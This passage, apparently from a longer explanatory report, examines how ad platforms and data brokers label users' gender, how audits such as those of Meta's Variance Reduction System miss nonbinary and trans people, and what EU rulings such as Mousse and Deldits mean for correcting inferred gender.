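They also checked whether users of unknown gender could change their conclusions, by simulating a gender for each unknown impression. One version gave each impression a 50% chance of being male. Another used 58%, the web-traffic company SimilarWeb's estimate of the male share of Google's users. Two more used the male share among the labelled impressions, which was about 55% for the original click campaign. They ran each version 1,000 times, and in most versions the split budget was still closer to balance than the original.

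The results changed little because, even if a fifth of impressions were unknown, the skew would move only from 0.55 to 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.54 in the first version and to about 0.556 in the second. This is a reasonable check on the balance between men and women, but it doesn't cover nonbinary people, because every simulated user is male or female.

### Who is in the unknown group?

A missing label mostly reflects a lack of data, so Google's unknown group is a poor proxy for its nonbinary users. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 users are nonbinary, and 40 of those 50 are in the unknown group because they gave a custom answer or none. Suppose also that a fifth of the other 9,950 users, or 1,990 people, are unknown for lack of data. Only 40 of the 2,030 unknown users, about one in 50, would be nonbinary. An advertiser could not use the group to find nonbinary people, and a researcher who reported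 its results as "nonbinary" would mostly be describing men and women.

Excluding the group would still affect nonbinary people most, removing 80% of them and 20% of everyone else in this example. A trans woman who had told Google she was a woman would be unaffected, but one who had chosen "rather not say" for privacy would miss the ad.

The real proportions are unknown. Corpus and Koenecke say that nonbinary people are more likely to have no gender label, but the sources they cite don't count the nonbinary people in the unlabeled group. The best support for the claim is Google's statement to The Markup about which category it puts custom gender answers in. The evidence on people with low incomes is stronger, because Neumann and Tucker measured how often data brokers had no profile of them.

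### Meta's correction for housing, job and credit ads

Corpus and Koenecke cite a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which ads for science and technology careers were meant to be gender-neutral but reached more men, partly because women were more expensive to reach. Meta's Variance Reduction System, which is meant to counter such gaps, came out of a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing ads. Meta later extended it to job and credit ads.

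The system starts from the users who match an advertiser's targeting choices. Meta estimates what share of all recent ad impressions in that audience went to men and what share to women. Once the ad is running, Meta compares those "eligible" shares (E) with the shares of the ad's own impressions (D). Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for gender as

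variance = ½ × (|E_male − D_male| + |E_female − D_female|)

If men and women are each eligible for half the impressions and men get 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This means 10% of all impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible shares.

Meta reduces the variance by changing bids. Ads compete in an auction for each space, and an ad's score is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, plus a score for the ad's quality. For example, a job ad with a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05 would score 0.25 and lose to a rival ad on 0.28. If the system raised the bid by a fifth, the job ad would score 0.29 and win.

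The software that makes this choice does not receive the user's gender. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), it uses a numerical summary of the user's past activity and periodic updates on the ad's overall variance. It learned beforehand, in simulations, which adjustments tend to reduce variance for which kinds of user.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), a consulting firm's review of Meta's compliance, reports that between May and August 2023, 94.5% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions had a gender variance of 10% or less, above the target of 87.2%.

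Those figures cannot show whether nonbinary people saw the ads. Meta counts anyone who has not reported being male or female as "unknown" and omits their impressions from the gender calculation. A trans woman who has told Facebook she is female is counted with the other women, so the figures also cannot show whether trans women see fewer housing ads than cisgender women do. It is less clear how Meta counts people with a custom gender, because in Bivens's older test the stored gender value depended on the pronoun the user chose.

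The system can still affect what nonbinary people see. If a job ad is reaching too few women, the software may raise the bid for users whose activity resembles that of the women the ad isn't reaching, and some of those users may be nonbinary. Whether this helps or hurts nonbinary people depends on whose activity theirs resembles.

Adding an unknown category to the formula would not be enough to detect a gap in delivery to that group. If the eligible audience is 49.5% men, 49.5% women and 1% unknown users, and an ad reaches only men and women, in equal numbers, the three-group variance is ½ × (0.005 + 0.005 + 0.01) = 0.01. That is 1%, well within Meta's stricter threshold of 5%.

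Guidehouse examined the omitted impressions, which include those of people whose race Meta could not estimate, and concluded that there were too few to affect Meta's compliance. That conclusion does not show whether the people omitted were missing housing ads.

Imana and colleagues criticise the settlement more broadly. It counts impressions rather than people, so Meta could reduce the variance by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women. It also allows "levelling down". If an ad's target audience is half men and half women, but 600 men and 400 women see it once each, Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing it to only 400 men, without reaching any more women.

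Researchers ran pairs of campaigns for the same ad, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced the variance, but the ads reached fewer people for the money. Splitting the budget by group gave better results for every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. Because advertisers can't target these ads by gender, Meta would have to split the budget itself. It would also need to set aside a share for users whose gender is unknown, or the split would exclude them.

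Court oversight of the system was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. In June 2026, Meta's *Ads and Commerce* developer pages still included rules requiring advertisers to declare housing, employment and financial ads. Those rules restrict whom an advertiser can target, but they do not show that Meta still adjusts ad delivery.

### What audits have not measured

Outside researchers usually test delivery with paired ads, which they run to the same audience at the same time. One ad might be for a job that mostly men do and the other for a job that mostly women do. Since competition and the time of day affect both ads equally, a difference in who sees them suggests that the platform's software caused it.

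The method requires researchers to know the viewers' genders, which platforms do not always report. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) therefore used viewers' locations as a proxy for gender on LinkedIn. LinkedIn hides the location when an ad has two or fewer viewers in a place, which hid the locations of between 31% and 43% of the people reached.

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) showed that wrong labels tend to hide skew. If 60% of an ad's viewers are men, and a tenth of men are labeled women and a tenth of women are labeled men, the ad appears to have 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% male viewers. The skew in the state agency's campaign may therefore have been slightly larger than 0.55. The paper's correction for this error and the usual paired-ad test both assume an audience of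 two groups.

No published audit seems to have measured whether nonbinary people see fewer ads for jobs, housing or public services than men and women, or whether trans women and trans men see the same ads as other women and men. The Markup showed that employers could exclude people whose gender was labeled "unknown" and that some did, but nobody has estimated how many nonbinary people missed a job ad as a result, or determined whether this kept anyone from getting a job.

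Researchers could find out who misses these ads by recruiting a panel of volunteers who state their gender and whether they are trans, then install a tool like Ad Observer that records the ads they see. If 10% of cisgender users and 5% of nonbinary users saw a given type of job ad in a month, a study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to compare people of similar age, location and occupation, since those affect which job ads people see.

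## Would more accurate or more detailed labels solve the problem?

More accurate labels would help trans men and trans women whom companies list as the wrong gender. They would not help people whose tastes are unusual for their gender, or nonbinary people if the only labels are male and female. More detailed labels could include nonbinary people, but anyone with the data could then see who is nonbinary or trans. Asking people their gender works better than guessing it, and much advertising could do without gender. But if companies hold no gender data, it is hard to check whether they treat people of different genders equally.

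| Remedy | Wrong label | No correct option | Correct label that says little about tastes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prediction | Reduces it | No effect | No effect | More data about each person |
| A third category | Little effect | Helps some people | No effect | Separates a small group from everyone else |
| Free self-description | Fixes it for those who answer | Fixes it | No effect | Answers are hard to group and can be easy to trace |
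| A label the user can see and correct | Fixes it if the user notices | Depends on the options | No effect | The mislabelled person does the work |
| Gender kept out of ad systems | Stops it affecting ads directly | Same | Helps | Advertisers can't balance audiences, and behaviour still reflects gender |
| No gender data at all | Removes it | Removes it | Helps | Unequal treatment is hard to measure |

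### Better guesses and a third category

A company that lists a trans woman as male can correct the label in two ways. It can replace the old record with newer evidence, such as the name she uses now, so that her file looks like any other woman's. Or it can keep the old record and gather more signals until its software detects that the record is outdated, in which case the company has in effect learned that she is trans. Replacing the record is safer and needs less data, but a broker that merges files from several sellers may end up with both labels anyway.

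Perfect labels would still be a poor guide to taste, as Roy and colleagues found with film ratings.

Software could also try to predict a third category, but nonbinary people are such a small group that even a good program would probably be wrong about most of the people it put there. If 50 of 10,000 users were nonbinary, a program that correctly labelled 90% of them and wrongly labelled 2% of everyone else as nonbinary would label 45 nonbinary people correctly and 199 men and women wrongly. Fewer than one in five of the people it labelled nonbinary would be nonbinary. For half of those labels to be correct, the program would have to mislabel fewer than about one in 200 men and women.

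A third category that people choose for themselves avoids those errors, but it makes them easier to single out. In the earlier example of Google's unknown group, 40 nonbinary people were mixed in with 1,990 others, so an advertiser could not pick them out. If advertisers could select "nonbinary" as a separate option, a clothing company could reach those 40 people, and so could a group that wanted to harass them. A platform could avoid this by storing the answer without offering it to advertisers, and by including these users in every campaign that isn't limited to men or women.

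### Asking people and letting them correct the record

Quaresmini and Zanotti point out that some people reject gender labels altogether, so no list of categories, however long, would classify them correctly. A text box gives everyone a correct option, since people can write their own label or leave it blank.

Advertisers buy access to groups, and a free-text gender field would produce many tiny ones because many nonbinary people describe their gender with words other than "nonbinary". The platform would have to sort the answers into larger groups, much as Facebook grouped users by pronoun, or leave people with uncommon answers out of gendered audiences. A rare answer can also identify someone in a file without names, for example if only one customer in a small town has entered a particular term.

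People also need a reason to answer honestly. A writer for the trade publication AdExchanger described filling in surveys in a mobile game to earn points. After questions about sexual orientation and gender identity, the surveys rejected the writer, apparently for not being transgender, so the writer started giving answers that seemed likely to qualify. Someone was evidently looking for trans consumers and probably paying for answers from people who were not trans.

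Letting people see and correct a label helps only if they look for it. On X, many people did not know they had a label. Few people seem to use their rights against data brokers either. According to Bloomberg Government, nearly 150 of the brokers registered in California, about a quarter, reported receiving no deletion requests. Correcting a label at one company also leaves copies at other companies unchanged, as with Kit's loyalty card.

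Fairness through Feedback, a 2025 proposal by Quaresmini and Zanotti, would make correction part of how software guesses a person's gender from their face. The proposal is modeled on how people correct someone who misgenders them.

1. It takes a photo of the user's face and guesses "man" or "woman".
2. It shows the guess and gives the user five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary".
3. If the user types one of those, the program stores the user's answer instead of its guess.
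4. If the user types nothing, the program keeps the guess.

This is better than current face software, which offers no way to object. It would correct the label of a trans man misclassified as a woman, if he answered in time, and it gives nonbinary people an option that the classifier lacks. The classifier's training photos are labelled only male or female, so its accuracy for nonbinary people is zero.

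The proposal also counts a lack of response as agreement. If 100 nonbinary people use the program and 30 look away or don't understand the prompt, it records those 30 as men or women, and a later buyer of the data might think those people had confirmed their labels. The published code also keeps the original guess when someone types an unlisted answer such as "agender", although Quaresmini and Zanotti say that designers can easily add more labels.

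The user also sees the wrong guess before they can correct it. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a survey in which 59% of nonbinary people said that others misgendered them every day. Under the program, the same people would also be asked to correct machines, and Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that this burden may be unjust.

Quaresmini and Zanotti consider the objection that the program could just ask people their gender, and they largely accept it. They say that the extra step makes the software slower and less automatic, but that fairness justifies this. That is a good answer to an engineer who wants full automation, but a poor one to someone who would prefer a form that asks the question, which would be faster and fairer. Their other reason is that users could volunteer photos and corrections, which would provide better training data. But they also argue that nobody can infer gender from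 a face, so it's unclear how more photos would improve the program. A collection of faces labelled "non-binary" would also be dangerous if it leaked.

Quaresmini and Zanotti would allow face-based gender recognition only where the result does not decide who gets a service or an advantage. This limit may matter more than the program they propose. A clothing website could use the technology to choose which section to open first, but a women-only app could not use it to decide whom to admit. By the same rule, nobody could use it to choose who sees a job ad.

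Quaresmini and Zanotti have not released their prototype, and they report no trial with users. The method also works only if the person cooperates and has a screen, so it can't correct a broker's file or a gender inferred from camera footage in a shopping centre.

### Leaving gender out

A platform could let people state their gender on their profiles but keep the answer out of its ad system. Advertisers could not select, exclude or bid by gender, and the menswear shop that never reached Kit would have to use Kit's interest in jackets to do so. This would give people some of what they told Sampson and colleagues they wanted, and it fits Pinney and colleagues' advice against personalising recommendations by gender.

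Dropping gender labels would be hardest on advertisers whose ads are relevant only to people with certain anatomy. A clinic that offers cervical screening would pay roughly twice as much to reach each person who needs it if half of its audience had no cervix, though its ad would also reach trans men labeled male. The state agency that ran the small-business ads could no longer use gender labels to check and balance the ads' audience.

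Deleting gender data entirely also protects people if the company is hacked or sold. But users' behaviour still reveals gender, as the podcast recommender showed, so others can still guess it. A company without this data will also have trouble checking whether it treats men and women differently.

### How an accurate file can expose someone

A file that lists a person as transgender can out them to anyone who buys, steals or demands it. Male/female labels can also out people, because a buyer who has both old and current records can look for people whose label has changed.

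Improving label accuracy for cisgender people would make trans people's records stand out more. At present, most people whose two files disagree would be cisgender, because labels are wrong so often. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people are trans and that the files disagree for 80 of them. If the files also disagree for 6% of the cisgender people, that adds 594 mismatches, and only about 12% of all mismatches belong to trans people. If better software cuts that 6% to 0.5%, the number of cisgender mismatches drops to about 50, and more than 60% of all mismatches belong to trans people.

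Governments often hold both a person's sex recorded at birth and their current gender marker. Since a Supreme Court ruling in November 2025, the US government has been able to require that passports show the sex recorded at birth, with no "X" option. Ringrose, Larkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gender Politics and the Weaponization of Personal Data* that passport data feeds into travel, banking and security systems. A bank that copies the passport marker and also asks customers their gender would then have conflicting entries for many of its trans customers. In Kansas, the state told hundreds of trans people that their driving licences and IDs were no longer valid under a new law, according to 404 Media. To find them, the state presumably had to know that the marker on their licence differed from an earlier one.

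### What companies have sold

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 show that intimate data is for sale and that some brokers hold data on gender identity. None of the reports seems to document the sale of a list that identifies trans people.

The clearest evidence of completed sales comes from The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026). Consumers asked a major data broker for their files and learned that the recipients of their data included Disney, General Motors, insurers and banks. The files covered things such as the consumers' weight, how much they drank and how likely they were to get a mammogram. This shows that brokers sell guesses about people's bodies to ordinary companies, but the report is not specifically about trans people.

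The Capitol Forum's *LiveRamp* (2025) describes a list of more than 500,000 audience segments offered in a marketplace run by LiveRamp, a data broker that connects people's devices, accounts and addresses through a single ID. The investigation does not show who bought the data. One segment covered likely voters who were LGBTQIA+ political activists, described as people who defend the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and other groups. Many such people are cisgender, so the segment is a poor way to find trans people, though it could help someone find their supporters.

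LiveRamp's policy bans segments about sexual orientation or a person's known health conditions, but one company in the marketplace offered 90 segments of people "likely to have" particular conditions. The bans therefore give trans people little protection, particularly since a seller can describe a guess about someone as an interest. Leaving names out of the segments doesn't help much either, because a buyer can show the people in a segment an ad that leads to a form asking for their name or email address, as The Capitol Forum explains.

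The evidence from California's registry is broader but less specific. Of the eight brokers on EPIC's list that reported collecting gender identity, three also reported giving or selling data to the US federal government. Two of those three also reported giving or selling data to law enforcement. None of the eight was among the brokers that later told EPIC their entries were wrong.

However, the registry does not show which data went to whom. A broker could have sold company email addresses to the government but not gender identity data. The "gender identity" data may also be only a male/female column. CalPrivacy has found that some brokers filed incorrect information, and EPIC notes that errors could go either way, so some brokers may have failed to report sales they made.

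### What governments have sought

The US Department of Justice has tried to get trans people's names from hospitals, but nobody has shown that it has sought them from advertising companies. In July 2025 it announced that it had sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors, hospitals and clinics in its investigations of gender-affirming care for minors. Ringrose and colleagues report that at least one subpoena demanded patients' names, dates of birth, social security numbers and intake forms. They also report that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, allows disclosure to law enforcement for investigations. The demands had continued for more than a year by September 2026, according to Lambda Legal's *3 Things to Know About Privacy and Your Medical Records* (2026).

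Courts have disagreed about these demands. In June 2026, Simmons-Duffin reported that the department could not get the files in California for the time being (*Trump's DOJ can't get names and medical files of trans youth*, 2026). The same month, a federal judge temporarily blocked subpoenas for records from New York hospitals (Associated Press, *Judge temporarily blocks subpoenas in criminal probe of transgender care*, 2026). In August, the Second Circuit kept a block in place for New York City patients (The Advocate, *Trans kids' medical records remain private after Trump DOJ loses again*, 2026). But in another ruling that month, a federal appeals court sided with the government, holding that the goal of ending gender-affirming care was not improper and could not be a reason to quash a subpoena (ABC News, *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena*, 2026).

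These cases concern medical records, which are far more reliable than an advertiser's guess, but they show that a government wants lists of trans people and will go to court for them. A hospital can contest a subpoena, but the people in a broker's file usually don't know that anyone has bought it. Ringrose and colleagues describe government purchases of brokers' data as routine. *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports allegations that brokers broke Maryland law by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies. If agencies already buy data to find immigrants, they could also buy it to find trans people, though this has not been documented.

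Privacy policies are even weaker evidence. In January 2026 TikTok asked its US users to accept a policy that listed "status as transgender or nonbinary" among the sensitive information it might receive, as the security software company Malwarebytes (2026) reported. The passage concerned what people reveal in their own posts and survey answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *TikTok users panic over the app's 'immigration data' collection* that the alarming wording was not new. In a version from May, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *TikTok Privacy Policy* (2026), TikTok explained that the listed categories are those that state privacy laws treat as sensitive. The policy shows that TikTok may hold such information when users post it, but not that TikTok labels anyone as trans or sells such a label.

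### Is guessing someone's gender ever justified?

Dong and Wang argue that software that predicts gender is always illegitimate, but that its output can still validly measure some kinds of discrimination. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, both in how they see themselves and in how others recognise them. Such a prediction should not override what people say about themselves. A measurement is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

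An algorithm can be valid without having legitimate authority. Dong and Wang give the example of an oppressive state whose algorithm correctly identifies the people the state wants to mistreat.

Dong and Wang call a prediction "imputation" when someone uses it only to describe or audit a system, and draws conclusions about groups and not individuals. They consider imputation illegitimate too, because it rests on guesses that people did not agree to. But they compare it to infringing a right, which may sometimes be permissible if there is a justification.

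Their argument about validity depends on the trans writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional and oppositional sexism. Traditional sexism treats men and masculinity as better than women and femininity. Oppositional sexism targets people who depart from what others expect of their gender, including trans, nonbinary and gay people. A trans woman can face both at once.

Traditional sexism often depends on how others perceive a person. A recruiter who rejects a CV because the name on it is Emma does not know Emma's gender identity. A name-based estimate can therefore be a good measure of this kind of bias, provided it estimates the gender recruiters infer from the name. Asking applicants their gender identity could even be a worse measure. For the pay gap between men and women, however, Dong and Wang consider people's own answers the appropriate data and guesses from online photos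 invalid.

They also recommend adding up probabilities instead of giving each person a label. If 77% of people called Leslie are women, 100 applicants called Leslie should count as 77 women and 23 men. Labelling each of them female would count 100 women and no men. This method gives a better total without a firm claim about any one Leslie, but it works only if the 77% is right for those applicants.

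By the same reasoning, an auditor could use a platform's own labels to check whether it shows job ads to fewer people labelled female, since the ad system may act on exactly those labels. Corpus and Koenecke did something close to this with Google's labels.

This method fails for trans and nonbinary people. A trans woman called Emma and a cisgender woman called Emma get the same score, so if recruiters or ad systems treat them differently, the women's average hides the difference. A nonbinary person with a score of 0.9 counts as nine-tenths of a woman. When the harm is misgendering, the auditor's software can repeat the mistake it is supposed to find. A broker labelled Kit "F" because of an old first name. An auditor who looked up the same name would also get "F" and conclude that the broker was right.

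Dong and Wang allow one partial exception. Software might recognise visible signs that a person does not conform to gender norms, and so measure discrimination against people who look unconventional. It would miss trans people who look conventional and include cisgender people who don't. An oppressive state would also want such software, because it could pick out gender-nonconforming people.

Os Keyes, a researcher who studies data and gender, takes a stricter position. According to Dong and Wang, Keyes argued in 2018 that a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent is "a contradiction in terms". On this view, neither a more accurate classifier nor a third label helps, because the person still has no say. Keyes also warned that such software could end up controlling access to bathrooms.

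The best reply in defense of Dong and Wang's position is that refusing all estimates also harms people. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of borrowers' race to detect disparities in car loans, and companies and politicians who wanted to weaken the regulator attacked the estimates as invalid. Claiming that every such estimate is worthless makes that attack easier. Trans women would be among those harmed if nobody could measure bias against women.

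Keyes's side also has a strong reply, which is that tools outlast the purposes people build them for. Dong and Wang themselves note that the method for estimating race came from research on health disparities and could equally be used to target ads at individuals. Ringrose and colleagues, who include Keyes, argue that data collection creates new means of surveillance and control even when it begins with the best intentions. The audits also mostly benefit women as a group, while the harm from the guesses falls on trans and nonbinary people. Dong and Wang concede that imputation prioritizes one kind of discrimination over the other.

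In practice, Dong and Wang disagree with Keyes less than it first appears. Dong and Wang would allow imputation only for benefits that no other reasonable method can achieve, and only with the harm kept as low as possible. This rules out guessing a user's gender to sell handbags, or for an audit by a platform that could ask its users. The remaining cases are mostly outside audits, where researchers have names or photos but no way to ask. Dong and Wang have the better argument for comparing men with women in those cases, as long as the researchers publish only totals and delete the individual scores. Keyes's objection is much harder to answer once anyone keeps a guess next to a person's name.

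### The auditor's dilemma

Auditors need gender data to tell whether a system treats people unequally, but collecting that data could expose the people it describes. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders from collecting demographic data so that prejudiced lenders could not use it. But Dong and Wang point out that missing data of this kind makes disparities hard to measure.

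According to *Trans Digital Rights* (Reia, Leach and Li, 2025), trans communities need governments to count them, but being visible in a dataset can be dangerous, so some choose "strategic invisibility". Reia and colleagues also describe communities that collect data about themselves to be visible to policymakers without becoming targets.

A third party, such as a university or an LGBTQ+ organisation, could partly solve this by holding the answers of a volunteer panel like the one suggested earlier for job ads.

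1. Volunteers of all genders tell the third party their gender and whether they are trans, and each gets a random code.
2. A browser tool, or the platform itself, records which ads each code received. The platform never sees the survey answers.
3. The third party combines the two sets of data and publishes only group totals, leaving out groups so small that a total could identify someone.
4. It then destroys the list that connects codes to people.

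Parts of this already exist, such as the survey panel that Neumann and colleagues used and the outside review of Meta's housing ads. Recruiting cisgender people too is important, because otherwise the participant list would be a list of trans people. A government could still subpoena the third party, as the US Justice Department did with hospitals, so the last step should happen quickly.

People who volunteer may also differ from people who don't. Dong and Wang note that optional questions on sensitive subjects produce biased samples for this reason. For example, 200 of 1,000 nonbinary users might be open about their gender and join the survey. If 10% of those 200 see a certain job ad but only 5% of the other 800 do, the survey estimate would be 10%, while the true figure is 6%. If 10% of cisgender users also see the ad, the auditor would wrongly report no gap.

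Another technique, randomised response, protects people even from the survey's organisers. Each person privately tosses a coin. On heads they truthfully answer the question "Are you trans?", and on tails they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about anyone. If p is the share who say yes, the estimated share of trans people is

2 × (p − 0.25)

so 25.5% saying yes implies that 1% are trans. The trouble is that the coin tosses add a lot of noise. With 10,000 respondents the margin of error is about ±1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the group itself, compared with ±0.2 points for a direct question. Matching the direct question would take about 77 times as many people. This might suit a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but not a university survey.

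Auditors can also avoid real people's data by using test accounts. They could create accounts that differ only in the pronouns or gender on the profile and compare the ads each one gets, much as Rotar and colleagues changed the pronoun in a prompt. This method records no real person's gender, so it can't misgender anyone. The results would show how a platform responds to a stated gender, but not what happens to a trans woman with fifteen years of browsing history and an old name in a broker's database.

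## What legal rights do people have over an inferred gender?

People in the European Union can usually ask a company what gender it holds for them, and can require it to stop using that gender for marketing. They can also demand a correction, but it is less clear how far that right applies to an inferred gender. In the United States, rights differ by state, and the laws that protect transgender or nonbinary status probably do not cover a plain "M" or "F" label. California residents can use a single request to have every registered data broker delete their data, but that request does not cover companies they deal with directly, such as Google or X.

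### Gender under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to data on traits such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health, sex life and sexual orientation. A company needs explicit consent, or another narrow exception, to use such data. Gender is not on the list, as Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out, so the ordinary rules apply to a male or female label.

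Data that show someone is transgender may have more protection. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's list of specially protected data also covers data that reveal a listed trait indirectly, such as a spouse's name that reveals sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a record of someone's searches for hormone treatment could count as health data. A leaked draft of the European Commission's 2025 plan to amend the GDPR would have limited the extra protection to data that reveal a trait directly, but the Commission dropped that limit before publishing the plan, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*.

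The ordinary rules, published on EUR-Lex, still give people several rights that matter for a gender label.

| Right | What the company must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 14) | Tell people it got their data from elsewhere, and from what source | Does not apply if telling them would take disproportionate effort |
| Access (Article 15) | Provide a copy of the data, any information on their source, and the recipients | The person must know which company to ask |
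| Correction (Article 16) | Correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data | Accuracy depends on what the data are for |
| Notice to recipients (Article 19) | Pass on corrections and deletions to everyone who received the data | Does not apply if this is impossible or disproportionate |
| Objection (Article 21) | Stop using the data for direct marketing, including profiling for it | Other uses may continue |

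In the EU, if the supermarket corrected the name on Kit's loyalty card, Article 19 would normally require it to tell the brokers that had received the old name. This notice would not automatically correct the brokers' "F", because that is their own guess.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues note that it is unclear whether inferred data count as personal data. If they don't, none of these rights apply to an inferred gender. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but the Court of Justice has reached different conclusions about whether assessments of a person qualify. In 2014 it held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts in it were. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper were the candidate's personal data. An inferred gender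 seems closer to the examiner's comments, since it is a judgement about one person that affects how a company treats them, so the argument for counting it as personal data is stronger.

If a company has attached an inferred gender to a browser and can show that it cannot tell whose browser it is, it does not have to answer an access or correction request unless the person supplies information that identifies them. Someone who wants to see the label may first have to connect their name to a device that the company knew only by a code.

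Seeing the label also doesn't tell people how it was inferred. The GDPR entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, at least those with legal or similarly significant effects. An ad for handbags is unlikely to have such an effect, but losing the chance to see job ads, as could happen under Google's old rules, might. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues add that the right of access does not normally extend to other people's data, which makes it hard to check how a company reached its inference.

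### Correcting a label can reveal more than the label did

A trans woman who asks a broker to change "M" to "F" has to tell it her gender. If the broker doubts her, it may ask for evidence, and a medical certificate would reveal that she is trans. The broker would then have a correct and much more sensitive record in place of a wrong guess. If she proves her identity with an old document, that document would appear to confirm the "M".

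Objecting to direct marketing reveals less about a person, because they do not have to give a reason or say which label would be right. It suits someone who wants no gendered ads, but not a trans woman who wants to receive a shop's women's catalogue.

### Mousse: a train ticket and a title

SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required every customer to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, a French LGBTQ+ rights association, complained to the country's data protection regulator, the CNIL. In 2021 the CNIL rejected the complaint, partly on the ground that addressing customers by title was customary. Mousse challenged the decision before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

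The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the requirement in January 2025, as it explains in its press release *GDPR and rail transport* (2025). A company that lacks consent needs another legal ground for using personal data. The French court had asked about two, one of which covers data necessary to perform a contract. The judges found that a train company can carry passengers and write to them politely without knowing their gender, since it can use a greeting that suits everyone.

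The other ground is a company's "legitimate interests", which include marketing. The company must tell customers what the interest is when it collects their data, use only the data that is strictly necessary for it, and not rely on this ground if the customers' rights outweigh the interest. In the full judgment, *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (2025), the judges suggested that first and last names were enough to personalise messages. They also thought that people buying a ticket would not expect the company to use their title for marketing.

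The judges also rejected two better arguments. SNCF Connect said it needed the data for night trains with single-gender carriages, but it could have asked only the passengers who booked those trains. The CNIL argued that customers could object later. The judges answered that the right to object applies only to processing that is already lawful, so it cannot make an unnecessary question lawful.

The court's reasoning also applies to some commercial profiling. Strict necessity applies to an inferred gender as much as to one entered on a form, and a shop that knows Kit looks at jackets would have trouble showing that it also needs to label Kit "F". But the judges accepted that personalised advertising can be a legitimate interest, and said that a less intrusive alternative counts only if it is equally effective. An advertiser could therefore defend the label by showing that ads perform worse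 without it.

The larger gap is that the court assumed customers had not consented, so the case does not prevent a platform from asking users to agree to ad profiling and then using gender. Regulators can challenge consent that is not freely given and specific, but the necessity test would no longer apply.

The ruling may also help protect people from discrimination. The judges told the French court to consider the risk of discrimination based on gender identity under a 2004 directive on equal access to goods and services. They read the directive as covering discrimination that results from a change of gender identity. However, the directive does not apply to the content of advertising, and it is an open question whether an advertiser's choice of audience counts as "content".

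The Conseil d'État's *Association Mousse* (2025) applied the ruling that July. SNCF Connect could not require customers to give a title, but the judges said an optional question would have met the company's aim without breaking the GDPR. They did not decide whether a form that asks for a title must offer a third choice, so an optional question with two answers apparently remains lawful in France.

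### Deldits: when is a recorded gender inaccurate?

Deldits concerned an Iranian refugee in Hungary, whom the Court calls VP. VP obtained refugee status in 2014 on the basis of being transgender, with medical certificates stating that VP had been born female and had a male gender identity. The asylum office then registered VP as female. When VP asked for a correction in 2022, the office refused because VP had not provided proof of surgery.

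In March 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an authority must correct an inaccurate gender entry, and that accuracy depends on why the authority collected the data. If the purpose was to identify VP, who brought the case, the entry appears to refer to "lived gender identity" (*GDPR and transgender identity*, 2025). Hungary could not refuse the correction on the grounds that it had no procedure for legally recognising a change of gender.

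Authorities may ask for evidence that is reasonable and sufficient, such as a medical certificate, but never for proof of surgery. According to the judgment excerpted in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), the surgery requirement undermined the essence of the rights to bodily integrity and private life. The ruling does not require a company to demand a certificate before it corrects a marketing label, and demanding one seems unreasonable when a customer's own word would do.

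The right to correction binds companies as well as authorities, so Deldits helps a trans woman whose clothing shop lists her as male. If the shop uses the field to decide how to address her, "M" is inaccurate. A broker might avoid correction by defining the field differently. It could say that "F" means "shops like the women in our data", or that a 0.92 probability of being female was a fair estimate at the time. A court might decide that a column headed "gender" is a claim about gender, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on this.

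Hungary's highest court, the Kúria, has already accepted a similar argument from the state. Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, describes a trans woman who asked to change "male" to "female" in the national register of personal data and addresses. The court held that the entry was accurate, whatever her gender, because the register copies it from the birth register, which records sex at birth.

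Szabó, who heads legal aid at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and advised the woman's lawyer, argues that the two registers have different purposes. The birth register records a past event, while the other identifies people in daily life, and an "M" that no longer fits a woman makes her harder to identify. That seems the better reading of Deldits, since the Court tied accuracy to the purpose of the entry, not its source. Szabó planned to take the case to Hungary's Constitutional Court. If the Kúria's view prevailed and were applied to companies, a broker could defend an outdated "M" by showing that it had copied a public record faithfully.

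VP was a man whose record gave the wrong gender, so Deldits does not settle what happens when neither "M" nor "F" is correct. The GDPR lets people complete their data with a supplementary statement, which a nonbinary person could use to add a note to their file. Deletion is more useful to someone like Kit, because an ad system that reads only "M" and "F" would ignore the note.

### The Digital Services Act

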